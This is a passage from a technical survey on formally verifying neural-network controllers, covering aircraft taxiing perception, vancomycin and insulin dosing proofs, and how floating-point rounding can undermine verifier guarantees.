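The network is also a known function, from pixel values to estimates. To close the loop, a verifier needs one more function, from p and θ to the pixels. Geometry supplies part of it, because the camera's position determines where the runway's edges appear in the picture. But the brightness of each pixel also depends on the sun, clouds, rain, worn paint and tyre marks, and nobody can list every combination. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) gives a similar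 example from driving, where the set of all images that show a car 5 metres ahead has no precise mathematical definition.

The set of all possible combinations of pixel values includes every real image, but it also includes pictures of the runway from other positions. The network should give different estimates for those pictures, so the property would be false if it had to hold for the whole set.

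### Small pixel changes are not realistic changes

The network is the easier part of the problem, at least when it is small. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) reports robustness queries on a TaxiNet model with 27 × 54 inputs and about 11,700 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The queries were part of a search for "circuits", parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. Each query took three test images, let every pixel change by up to 0.005, and checked whether the circuit's output always stayed within 0.92 of the full network's, a tolerance about equal to the full network's typical error.

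Hadad and colleagues gave the verifier, α,β-CROWN, 45 seconds per query on a two-core processor to check circuits they had chosen by testing. About 5% of the queries timed out. The property being checked held in only 9.5% of the rest, so most queries ended with a counterexample, which is often easier to find than a proof. But when Hadad and colleagues required a proof each time they removed part of the network, they obtained a proved circuit in three minutes on average.

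If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is only slightly more than one step between the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image. A shadow or a tyre mark changes many neighbouring pixels at once by much more than that. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of lighting on Boeing's TaxiNet and found that the network put the heading in the right category for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

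Raising the limit on pixel changes does not solve this. To include a dark image, the limit might have to be half the brightness scale. The verifier would then also have to check images in which the centre line has vanished or moved.

Limits on each pixel are better suited to deliberate attacks. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a simulated attack that changes each pixel by at most 0.021 and steers the aircraft off the runway. A runtime filter computes where the aircraft could be, given the attack, and corrects the steering in about 0.03 seconds per step. In the example shown, the filter keeps the aircraft on the runway.

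### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues replaced the missing function with a second neural network that produces runway images. Their method has six steps:

1. Collect 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, with offsets up to 11 metres and heading errors up to 30 degrees. All come from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Reduce each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels and adjust it to the same average brightness.
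2. Train a generative adversarial network, which has two parts. The generator turns p, θ and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, into an image. The discriminator classifies images as real or generated, and training rewards the generator when the discriminator gets its images wrong. The extra numbers allow for differences between images from the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
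3. Train a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to reproduce the generator's images. Most verifiers need a network of this type.
4. Connect it to the taxiing network. The combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels.
5. Divide the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angle over all z₁ and z₂ between −0.8 and 0.8.
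6. Use the motion equations to find which cells the aircraft could move to next, and repeat this to get the reachable set.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. If it starts near the edge and points outwards, it is unknown whether it stays on the runway, and it probably has no room to turn back. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it provably reaches a small region around the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

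For the first property, the proof shows that if an aircraft starts in a proved cell, obeys the two motion equations and receives the generator's images, it never gets more than 10 metres from the centre line, whatever values between −0.8 and 0.8 z₁ and z₂ take at each step. Applying this to a real aircraft requires assuming that the generator can produce every image the camera could take from each position.

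Taken literally, this assumption probably fails even for the training images. Katz and colleagues did not expect exact matches, so they measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. For the generator they chose, the worst match differed slightly in the angle of the runway's edge line. But the proof uses only the range of steering angles in each cell, so it is enough to assume that every real image leads to a steering angle within that range, even if it matches no generated image. Katz and colleagues found that the network's estimates were similarly noisy on simulator and generated images, but they compared only a sample.

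They also had to decide which generated images counted as realistic. At first z₁ and z₂ ran from −1 to 1, but the generator often produced visible flaws near the ends of that range. Narrowing the range to ±0.8 removed 36% of the combinations of z₁ and z₂ values. This hardly affected the match with the training images, but that match does not establish whether the range is wide enough for another runway or another time of day.

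### Tighter proofs and better images

Some of the unknown results came from rounding the reachable set up to whole cells at every step, much like the growing boxes in the rotation example. Cai and colleagues reduced this rounding error by treating two steps of the loop as one large network, which shrank the region in which the aircraft provably settles from 661 cells to 240.

They also studied a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, using grey camera images of 32 × 32 pixels. They divided the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) used the same image generator and decided all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions from the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Most of those collisions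 would happen in the model even with full braking, so the network does not cause them.

Larger networks remain difficult to verify. On a colour version of the task, Akinwande and colleagues gave their verifier about 10 hours of GPU time for each of three perception networks. It proved 120 cells safe with a network of 98,000 parameters, but only 10 with a more modern network of 1.73 million parameters. Although harder to verify, the larger network estimated distances more than twice as accurately.

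Akinwande and colleagues mainly changed the generator. In the earlier design, z₁ and z₂ had no definite physical meaning, so a proof for all values between −0.8 and 0.8 did not correspond to any stated range of conditions. They instead use physical quantities, such as lighting, and train the generator on simulator images with known values of those quantities. An engineer can then read the result as a statement about a range of lighting levels. For the taxiing images, their generator had an average pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for the generator of almost the same size that Katz and colleagues verified. But the images were again all simulated, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

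### Error rates in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) measure how often the network is wrong and put those error rates into their model of the loop, instead of modeling the camera or the inside of the network. This works for a network of any size, including Boeing's.

They first divide the aircraft's offset into five bands and its heading into three, which gives 15 states. Then they run TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and count its errors. The table shows the results for heading.

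| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the offset. At each step, the model draws an estimated state at random using the probabilities in the tables, the controller chooses a command, and simple rules move the aircraft to its next state. The result is a Markov chain, a system in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next. The program PRISM computes the probability that the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centre line, or turns more than 35 degrees away from it, within a given number of steps.

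The first two steps can be calculated by hand. An aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight should get the command to go straight. At the measured rates, it gets that command 61% of the time and a command to turn right 27% of the time. Turning right takes it to the right of the line, pointing right. From there, the next command has a 3.7% probability of turning it further right, past the 35-degree limit. The probability of this sequence is 0.27 × 0.037, or about 1%. PRISM did the calculation for 30 steps in under 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

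The exact result is a probability for this Markov chain when the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight. It applies to the real aircraft only if the images in operation come from the same distribution as the 11,108 test images, which Păsăreanu and colleagues state as an assumption. The chain also draws each error independently of the previous one, but a real shadow can cause the same error several times in a row.

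This independence matters for a safeguard the paper tests. A check on the network's internal values accepts 82.1% of the images, and the heading estimates are right for 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. If the check rejects an image, the system takes another, and it gives up after ten rejections in a row. Under the model, the chance of giving up is about 3 in 100 million. But two pictures taken a moment apart look nearly the same, so if the check rejects the first, it will probably reject the second.

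Measured rates are also uncertain. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second program to compute confidence intervals, but it could not get past four steps in two hours. They left out any error that never occurred in the data, such as estimating "right" when the aircraft points left. No such errors occurred in 2,101 images, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. For an aircraft slightly left of the line and pointing left, the published model gives a chance of about 0.004% per step of a command to turn further left. An error rate of 0.14% would raise that chance to about 0.09%, or 20 times higher.

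Watson and colleagues dealt with part of the distribution problem by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark sets and building a separate Markov chain for each. The table gives the highest probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% probability of starting centred and straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
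| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is calculated as if the lighting changed at random from one step to the next, so it is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. Watson and colleagues also give a bound for sequences of unknown order and length. If every period has an error probability of at most e under suitable starting conditions, and those conditions still hold at the end of each period, then the probability of an error over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ. With e = 1%, the bound reaches about 40% after 50 periods. An expert still has to list the lighting and weather conditions in advance and provide images for each.

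*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that returns a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The set contains the true state with a chosen probability if new images resemble those used for calibration. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies the method to a simulated taxiing task with 15 states, in which a small robot replaces the aircraft.

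### Deriving what perception must achieve

Another approach is to leave perception out of the proof and calculate how good it has to be. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, first check that the controller is safe when every estimate is correct. They then work backwards from the unsafe states to find which sequences of estimates could lead there. This gives the weakest condition on perception that guarantees the modelled aircraft's safety, so any perception system that doesn't meet it can lead to a violation.

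In the 15-state model, for example, an aircraft already pointing left must not receive a command to turn further left. The controller gives that command if perception estimates that the aircraft is centred but pointing right, or right of the line and not pointing left. Perception must therefore never produce either estimate for an aircraft that points left.

Proving that the camera and network together meet such a condition is infeasible for the same reasons as before, so Păsăreanu and colleagues use it as a runtime monitor. The full condition refers to the aircraft's true position, which is not available to the system, so they derive a stricter version that refers only to the estimates. In effect, the monitor uses the commands so far to calculate where the aircraft could be, and it therefore depends on the motion model.

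Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a similar idea called a *perception contract*. For each true state x, the contract M(x) is a set of permitted estimates that must meet two requirements:

- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the system stays within a chosen set of safe states.
- **Conformance:** in every environment considered, the real estimate for state x lies in M(x).

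Researchers can prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the equations of motion. Conformance involves the camera, and they have only checked it against data.

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse during operation. A network they trained predicts which true states could have produced the current estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. In simulated driving in various weather conditions, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made the drives 2.8% longer on average. They suggest that the other 12 violations may be due to failures of conformance, which nobody had proved.

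### Whether a learned model only moves the problem

Both replacements for the camera rely on a new unproved claim in place of the original one, that TaxiNet makes good estimates from real images. The new claim is either that a generator covers all real images or that a set of test images is representative, and neither is easier to prove. Training the generator and TaxiNet on the same data can make this worse. If that data shows only dry runways, the generator will not produce wet ones, and the proof will cover only the images on which TaxiNet is most likely to work.

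No proof covers the real camera, as the objection says, but the remaining claim is much easier to test than the whole system. It usually takes a series of bad estimates to send an aircraft off the runway, so testing the whole system requires many complete taxi runs. The generator-based proof already covers every sequence of steering angles within the computed ranges, so engineers would only need to test whether each real image, taken at a known position, produces a steering angle within the range for that cell. They could do this with photographs from a real aircraft while a pilot steers. Neither Katz and colleagues nor Akinwande and colleagues did so, since all their images were simulated.

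Counterexamples are useful even if the generator misses many other images, because an engineer can try to reproduce the failures on the real system. Akinwande and colleagues cite work on robots in which failures found in a learned model also occurred in reality.

Testing single images can still leave a substantial chance that the proof won't cover a whole taxi run. If 10,000 independent photographs all passed, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence. A five-minute run with one steering decision per second involves 300 decisions, so if failures were independent, the chance of at least one image outside the proved range could be as high as 9%. Such an image would usually be harmless, but the proof would no longer cover that run. The 0.03% limit also applies only to conditions like those in the photographs, so tests on summer photographs would not establish a failure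 rate for snow.

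## Drug dosing: proofs about a simplified patient

Pharmacologists have standard equations for the concentration of a drug in the blood, whereas nobody has an equation for a camera image. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the simplest of these equations to prove that a neural network never gives a modelled patient too much vancomycin, however long the treatment lasts. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe infections. Too little may leave the infection uncured, too much can damage the kidneys, and the margin between the two is narrow.

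### From the patient to a property of the network

The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume V. The blood absorbs a dose at a rate set by a constant kₐ and loses the drug at a rate set by another constant, kₑ. At time t after a dose D, the concentration is

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

It rises to a single peak at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. If the patient gets doses D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on at intervals of T, the model adds up their contributions:

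total(t) = C(D₀, t) + C(D₁, t − T) + C(D₂, t − 2T) + …

A dose contributes nothing until the patient receives it. The safety property is that the total never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

A network verifier can't check this directly, because it involves exponentials and an unlimited number of doses. Sirman and colleagues therefore derived a simpler property. Let c be the concentration when the network chooses the next dose, f(c), and let K be the peak concentration caused by one unit of the drug. The property is

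c + K·f(c) ≤ C_safe  for every c from 0 to C_safe

For a given patient K is a fixed number, equal to e^(−kₑt*)/V, so the condition is linear in the network's output. If doses are at least t* apart, it implies the safety property:

1. When the network chooses a dose, the total concentration c is at most C_safe.
2. Every earlier dose is past its peak, so its contribution can only fall.
3. The new dose adds at most K·f(c).
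4. The total therefore stays at or below c + K·f(c), and so below C_safe, until the next dose. Then step 1 holds again.

The network property amounts to an upper limit of (C_safe − c)/K on each dose. A device could get the same guarantee with any network by reducing larger doses to this limit, much as a ModelPlex monitor blocks unsafe commands. The property sets no useful lower limit, so a network that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy it.

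### Which tool proves which part

The network has five inputs (drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated patients whose doses came from a simple rule. They divided the proof between Marabou, a network verifier, and Rocq, a proof assistant in which a person writes the argument and the computer checks every step.

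| Part of the proof | Tool |
|---|---|
| The network meets the dose condition for all five inputs in their permitted ranges | Marabou |
| kₐ, kₑ and V are positive, and kₐ differs from kₑ | Vehicle |
| The decimal bounds used in place of the exponentials are correct | Rocq |
| Any function that meets the dose condition keeps the modelled patient below C_safe | Rocq |

Vehicle is a language for writing properties of networks. It produces both the Marabou queries and the matching Rocq statement from a single specification, so the two halves of the proof concern the same property.

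No complete proof yet joins the two halves. Marabou's result enters Rocq as an assumption, with no certificate for Rocq to check. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that an error in Vehicle's translation or a bug in Marabou could therefore invalidate the whole result. Daggitt and colleagues, who describe the general method, expect solvers that can output checkable proofs to close this gap.

Sirman and colleagues also had to change the property, because Marabou would have to search for an input with c + K·f(c) > C_safe and it can't handle strict inequalities. They had to prove the stricter condition c + K·f(c) < C_safe instead, which no network can meet when c equals C_safe, so they required it only for c up to 99% of C_safe. Above that, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount ε, and the proof counts such a dose as zero. A real device would also have to round these doses down to zero.

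Sirman and colleagues also note that some systems have no linear property of the network strong enough to imply safety. Where one exists, finding and proving it takes a lot of expert time, which they think will put off companies without a safety-critical requirement. They also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients.

### Systems that automatic tools could not handle

Daggitt and colleagues write a complete system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S the ordinary software around it and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ of the whole, one looks for a network property ψ and proves two statements:

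ψ(N)

for every function f, if ψ(f) then Φ(W(S(f)))

A network verifier proves the first and a proof assistant proves the second. The second does not involve the network's weights, so only the first needs a new proof after retraining.

Daggitt and colleagues say that fully automatic closed-loop tools rarely handle more than a few hundred time steps, whereas a proof by induction has no such limit. They proved in four proof assistants that the car in the crosswind stays safe for unlimited time. Vancomycin is harder because each dose depends on all the earlier ones, and because the constants kₐ, kₑ and V stay as symbols in the Rocq proof so that one theorem covers every set of values. Marabou still requires numerical values, so a patient with different constants requires a new solver run.

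Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer had already divided the work in a similar way to obtain guarantees for aircraft that hold for unlimited time, but they connected the two proofs by hand. The main advances here are that software connects the proofs and that a general-purpose proof assistant gives access to large libraries of mathematics. The Rocq proof for vancomycin is about 1,200 lines long and uses about 200 results from such libraries.

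Sirman and colleagues believe the same approach would work for many systems in which the response to an action has a single highest peak. The argument also requires that the effects of separate actions add up, as they do in this model. Daggitt and colleagues did not attempt the ARCH-COMP benchmarks because these require nonlinear properties of the network, which Vehicle can express but can't yet pass to a suitable solver.

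### What the patient model leaves out

The model describes a drug taken by mouth, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections through a vein, because the gut absorbs very little of it. Sirman and colleagues chose a single compartment to keep the proof manageable, though they note that models with several compartments, which separate the blood from other tissues, are more accurate for vancomycin.

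They describe the sum over doses as an overestimate, reasoning that the body eliminates the drug faster at higher concentrations. But the formula for a single dose already assumes that elimination is proportional to concentration. Under that assumption the sum is exact, so it includes no safety margin. The total also leaves out any vancomycin in the blood before treatment starts, which influences the first dose but is not used after that.

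The most serious gap is that the network in the theorem receives the concentration computed by the model, not one measured in the patient. If the patient clears the drug more slowly than assumed, later doses do not adjust.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose V is 50 litres, kₐ is 1 per hour, the limit is 20 milligrams per litre, and the patient gets a dose every 12 hours. The assumed kₑ is 0.1 per hour, so the body removes half of the absorbed drug in about 7 hours. The peak then comes 2.6 hours after a dose, and K is 0.0155 milligrams per litre for each milligram given. The network always gives the largest dose the property allows, but the real patient's kₑ is 0.05 per hour.

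| Dose | Amount (mg) | Peak in the model (mg/L) | Peak in the real patient (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,292 | 20.0 | 22.1 |
| Second | 733 | 18.2 | 25.5 |
| Third | 806 | 18.4 | 28.3 |
| Fourth | 797 | 18.4 | 29.7 |
| Eventually | 798 | 18.4 | 31.5 |

The first dose already breaks the limit. After enough doses, the concentration in the real patient never returns to the safe range, because even at its lowest point, just before the next dose, it is 20.4. Marabou and Rocq would still accept the same proofs, because the error is in the value of kₑ.

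Such a patient is plausible. The kidneys remove most of the vancomycin, so kidney disease lowers kₑ. Too much vancomycin also damages the kidneys, so the treatment itself can lower kₑ. Sirman and colleagues cite a figure of 31.7% for the proportion of patients who suffered kidney damage from vancomycin in clinical practice.

### Insulin and learned models of the patient

Researchers have worked longer on neural networks for insulin dosing. People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin. An artificial pancreas measures their blood glucose every few minutes and controls an insulin pump to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Very low glucose can cause coma or death within hours, while high glucose mostly causes damage over years.

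*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) used the Dalla Man model, a detailed set of equations for glucose, to analyse a simple controller without a neural network. But the Dalla Man model has more than 40 parameters per patient, some of which change over time, and ordinary patient records are not enough to determine them.

*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) replaced the equations with networks trained on each patient's data. One network predicted the average glucose level 30 minutes ahead, and others predicted upper and lower bounds that the real level should rarely cross. A mixed-integer program, which encoded the networks in big-M form, then chose insulin doses that kept the predicted bounds within limits. The controller delivered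 only the first dose of the plan, took a new glucose reading and solved the problem again. If no plan met the limits, it relaxed some of them, and as a last resort it returned to the patient's usual background dose or shut off the pump.

In simulations, glucose was in range 93% of the time for six virtual patients based on the Dalla Man model, and 69% of the time for 15 patients from a clinical trial. A second network trained on the same data simulated each of those 15 patients. Dutta and colleagues acknowledged that this could make the results look better than they would in reality. The limits also applied only to the networks' predictions, so they protected a patient only to the extent that those predictions were accurate.

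Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, checked such predictions against the basic physiological fact that more insulin should not raise glucose when everything else is equal. They gave two copies of a network identical inputs, except that one copy received up to 0.1 units more insulin at one moment. A mixed-integer solver then looked for the largest increase in the predicted glucose level that the extra insulin could cause.

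They tested three small networks that predicted glucose an hour ahead. Two broke the rule badly. One counterexample used glucose readings from a real patient whose level had fallen to a dangerously low 43. Increasing a recent insulin dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the predicted glucose from 181 to 208. A controller that relied on this network might give more insulin to a patient who urgently needed sugar.

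The likely cause is that people take insulin before meals. The meal raises their glucose, but the networks had no information about meals, so training linked the rise to the insulin. In the third network, Kushner and colleagues restricted the signs of the weights so that extra insulin could never raise the prediction. It passed the check. Its typical error on test data was 46 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 46 and 47 for the other two, so test errors could not show which networks had learned the relationship backwards.

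A verifier can rarely find a fault in the system model. It can here because the model of the patient is itself a network and the correct direction of the effect is known in advance. For the racing car, nobody had written down a rule about reflections that a verifier could check.

Newer networks have the same problem. In *PMB-NN*, Zhang, Que and Wang (2026) trained several types on records from 25 people and tested whether an extra dose of insulin at high glucose lowered the forecast or left it unchanged. A GRU had the lowest error on the records that included background insulin, at 30 and 60 minutes ahead, but responded correctly in only 11% of typical tests. An LSTM responded correctly in 1% and a transformer in 41%. Zhang and colleagues' own network, which they trained to agree with a simple physiological model as well as with the data, responded correctly in 85%. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin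 Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) builds similar rules into a statistical model for the same reason.

The 85% comes from tests, whereas restricting the signs of the weights guarantees that the forecast changes in the right direction for every input. Neither guarantees that it changes by the right amount. In the network of Zhang and colleagues, 2 extra units of insulin already active in the body lowered the one-hour glucose forecast by a median of only 0.36 milligrams per decilitre, far less than in the physiological model. A controller that underestimates the effect of insulin can still give too much.

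### The cost of covering more patients

One remedy is to prove safety for a whole range of patients. In the vancomycin example, slower clearance always means a higher concentration for the same doses, so a proof for the slowest clearance in the range covers everyone in it. If the system assumes a kₑ of 0.05 for everyone, the regular dose falls from 798 to 468 milligrams. A patient with a kₑ of 0.1 then gets 41% less drug than the limit would allow, and their lowest concentration between doses falls from 7.6 to 4.5 milligrams per litre, which makes the infection more likely to survive.

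Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Safety Tube*, proved a result of this kind for insulin, using a fixed formula as the controller instead of a network. Their patient model includes the equation

G′ = −S·G − X·(G + G_b) + M

G is the difference between the glucose level and its resting value G_b, S is the strength of the body's own regulation, X is the action of insulin, and M is glucose from meals. The proof covers every patient whose parameters lie in known ranges, if M has a known maximum and six inequalities hold. One requires the available insulin action to outweigh the largest meal at the top of the safe glucose range. Another requires the body's own regulation to outweigh the insulin still acting after the pump stops at the bottom of that range. Wider parameter ranges make these conditions harder to meet.

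The proof also needs limits on the error in the estimated glucose and insulin levels. Singh and colleagues set them at three standard deviations. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the error in each estimate would exceed its limit about 0.3% of the time, or nearly once a day with a reading every five minutes.

Simulation can cover many parameters with less computation. *SENTIL* (2026) describes 1,000 simulated runs of an insulin pump model, which varied seven patient and sensor parameters and took 4.3 minutes. But even if all 1,000 runs were safe, the failure rate could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and that bound holds only if the simulated patients resemble the real ones.

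Measuring the patient during treatment avoids having to assume the worst for everyone. If the vancomycin system had used the real concentration before each dose but kept the wrong kₑ, the first peak would still have been 22.1, because clearance can't be inferred from a first measurement of zero. But the second dose would have been 328 milligrams instead of 733, and later peaks would have stayed below 20. This approach would require a blood sample and a laboratory result before every dose. Hospitals already monitor vancomycin levels, though less often, and Sirman and colleagues note that they still routinely miss their targets.

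Insulin pumps get frequent measurements, but the effect of a dose comes late. Insulin takes 20 to 30 minutes to start acting, according to Dutta and colleagues, and it can stay active for four hours. By the time a reading shows that a dose was too large, the insulin is already in the body. The most a pump can then do is turn itself off, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) points out, so the patient has to eat or drink sugar.

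The third remedy is to restrict who may be treated. Sirman and colleagues limit their proof to patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and 7,500 to 20,000 white blood cells per microlitre. These limits exclude some of the sickest patients, such as those with a fever above 40 °C. They do not exclude the patient in the example, because none of them concerns the kidneys. Testing kidney function before treatment would catch many such patients, but they would then need another form of dosing. The test would also have to be repeated in case kidney function got worse.

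Patients can also leave the permitted group by getting better. A healthy white blood cell count is roughly 4,000 to 11,000, so a patient's count may drop below 7,500 when the infection clears. Marabou's proof does not cover the network's next dose for that patient, who probably needs no more vancomycin.

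## Computer arithmetic: proofs about a network that is not the one that runs

A proof can mislead because the running network differs from the equations for it, just as the vancomycin proof can mislead because a real patient differs from the equations for the patient. Most verifiers treat weights, inputs and outputs as real numbers and assume that every sum and product is exact. A deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, CORA and several other leading tools that ignore this rounding, both in the network and in their own calculations. Most of the 2026 competition results for ACAS Xu are therefore about idealised versions of the ACAS Xu networks.

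### Why the order of an addition matters

Double precision, the most precise format in common use, stores 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Near 10¹⁶ it can represent only even whole numbers, so 10¹⁶ + 1 gets rounded to 10¹⁶. The result of adding 1 and 10¹⁶ and subtracting 10¹⁶ then depends on which step comes first:

(1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ = 0

1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) = 1

The exact answer is 1. If a network makes a car brake when this sum is above 0.5, the car will brake with one computer and not with another, even with the same weights and input.

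The numbers in ordinary networks are much closer together in size, so the errors are smaller. Most networks use 32-bit numbers, and each operation on them has a relative error of at most about 6 × 10⁻⁸. An error that small changes a decision only near a threshold. ACAS Xu, for example, selects the advisory with the lowest score, so rounding can determine which advisory the pilot gets if the scores for "clear-of-conflict" and "weak left" differ by only a hundred-millionth.

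Designers rarely choose the order in which a neuron adds up its many products. A graphics processor splits that work among parallel units. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out that ONNX, the file format for most competition networks, does not specify the order of operations. The same file can therefore give different outputs on different machines. Some accelerators also use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which makes rounding much coarser.

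Rounding can make an increasing function decrease in places. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029. So even if a proof shows that a network's output never falls as an input rises, the output can fall slightly when the network runs on a device.

### Sound in theory and sound in practice

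Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, whatever precision and order of operations the hardware uses. They proved that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, even if it uses interval arithmetic.

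The sum above shows why. A careful verifier rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up. If it subtracts first, it gets exactly 0, adds 1, and ends with an interval that contains only 1. This is correct for real numbers, but a computer that adds first outputs 0. If the verifier also adds first, it gets an interval from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2, then subtracts to get one from 0 to 2, which contains both outputs. The interval is only guaranteed to contain the computer's output if the computer uses the same order of operations as the verifier.

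Someone who controls the weights can build a network that exploits this gap. All the well-known verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested gave false guarantees for such networks. This is a serious problem for anyone who gets a network from a supplier they don't trust. The tests don't measure how often proofs fail for honestly trained networks.

The verifier has already returned "verified", and that result is true of the real-number network, so more computing time would not help here as it might with a timeout. The failure caused by the racing car's reflections is similar in this respect.

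Unlike reflections, rounding follows published rules, so one can calculate a limit e on the error without measuring anything, which nobody could do for the North Sea hub's simulator. Proving that the exact output is at most 0.6 − e therefore shows that the deployed output is at most 0.6. For the two-ReLU network in the first section, e is less than a millionth in 32-bit arithmetic and the maximum exact output is 0.5, so rounding cannot break the property y ≤ 0.6.

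### How often rounding breaks a proof

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presents inputs for which two verifiers' guarantees were false. One was a complete verifier, whose exact answers leave little margin to absorb rounding errors. Murray asked whether a more cautious method would be safe.

The method uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Let the margin be the gap between the highest score and a rival score. If

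margin > L·ε

for every rival, no input within a distance ε can change the classification. The program Murray tested does this calculation in exact fractions, and its developers have formally verified the program itself.

The program still issued false certificates. For three image classifiers, Murray found pairs of inputs that it certified as having the same class but that the 32-bit network classified differently. The inputs in each pair were about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ apart. People normally certify these classifiers at distances of 0.141 to 0.3, which are at least 70,000 times larger. A search around the certified test images found no false certificates at those distances.

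This is good evidence that rounding rarely matters for ordinary 32-bit networks with this method, although the search could have missed some cases. The evidence is weaker for a complete verifier, which can prove properties that hold by only a tiny margin. When Murray altered the weights to exploit the gap, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates for test images were false at the normal distances. The altered networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an accuracy test might not reveal the change.

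Verifiers can also report violations that do not occur when the code runs. Manino and colleagues converted competition networks to C code and ran the counterexamples for 208 properties that verifiers had refuted. For two of those properties, none of the counterexamples broke the property in the C code. Engineers can detect this kind of error by running each counterexample on the deployed system, but they have no equally simple test for a proof.

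### A bound that covers every order

One remedy is to calculate the largest error that any order of operations could cause. For a sum of n products a₁ to aₙ, ignoring a tiny term for numbers close to zero,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ ((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)·(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|)

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. For the sum of 1, 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶, the bound is about 6.7, so any computer that uses double precision must get a result between −5.7 and 7.7. This range includes both 0 and 1, but it is wide because the bound adds the sizes of two huge numbers that cancel in the sum.

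Murray carries this bound through the layers of a network, checking at each layer that no number becomes too large for the format. The test for a certificate then becomes

margin − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within ε. Suppose the margin is 0.70, L is 2 and ε is 0.3. The original test passes because 0.70 is more than Lε, which is 0.60. The new test also passes if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.02, but it fails if they are both 0.06.

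The stricter test certifies fewer inputs. The table shows how many test inputs each version certified in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in double precision before deployment and used the measurements to tighten the bounds.

| Task | Real arithmetic | With rounding bounds | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
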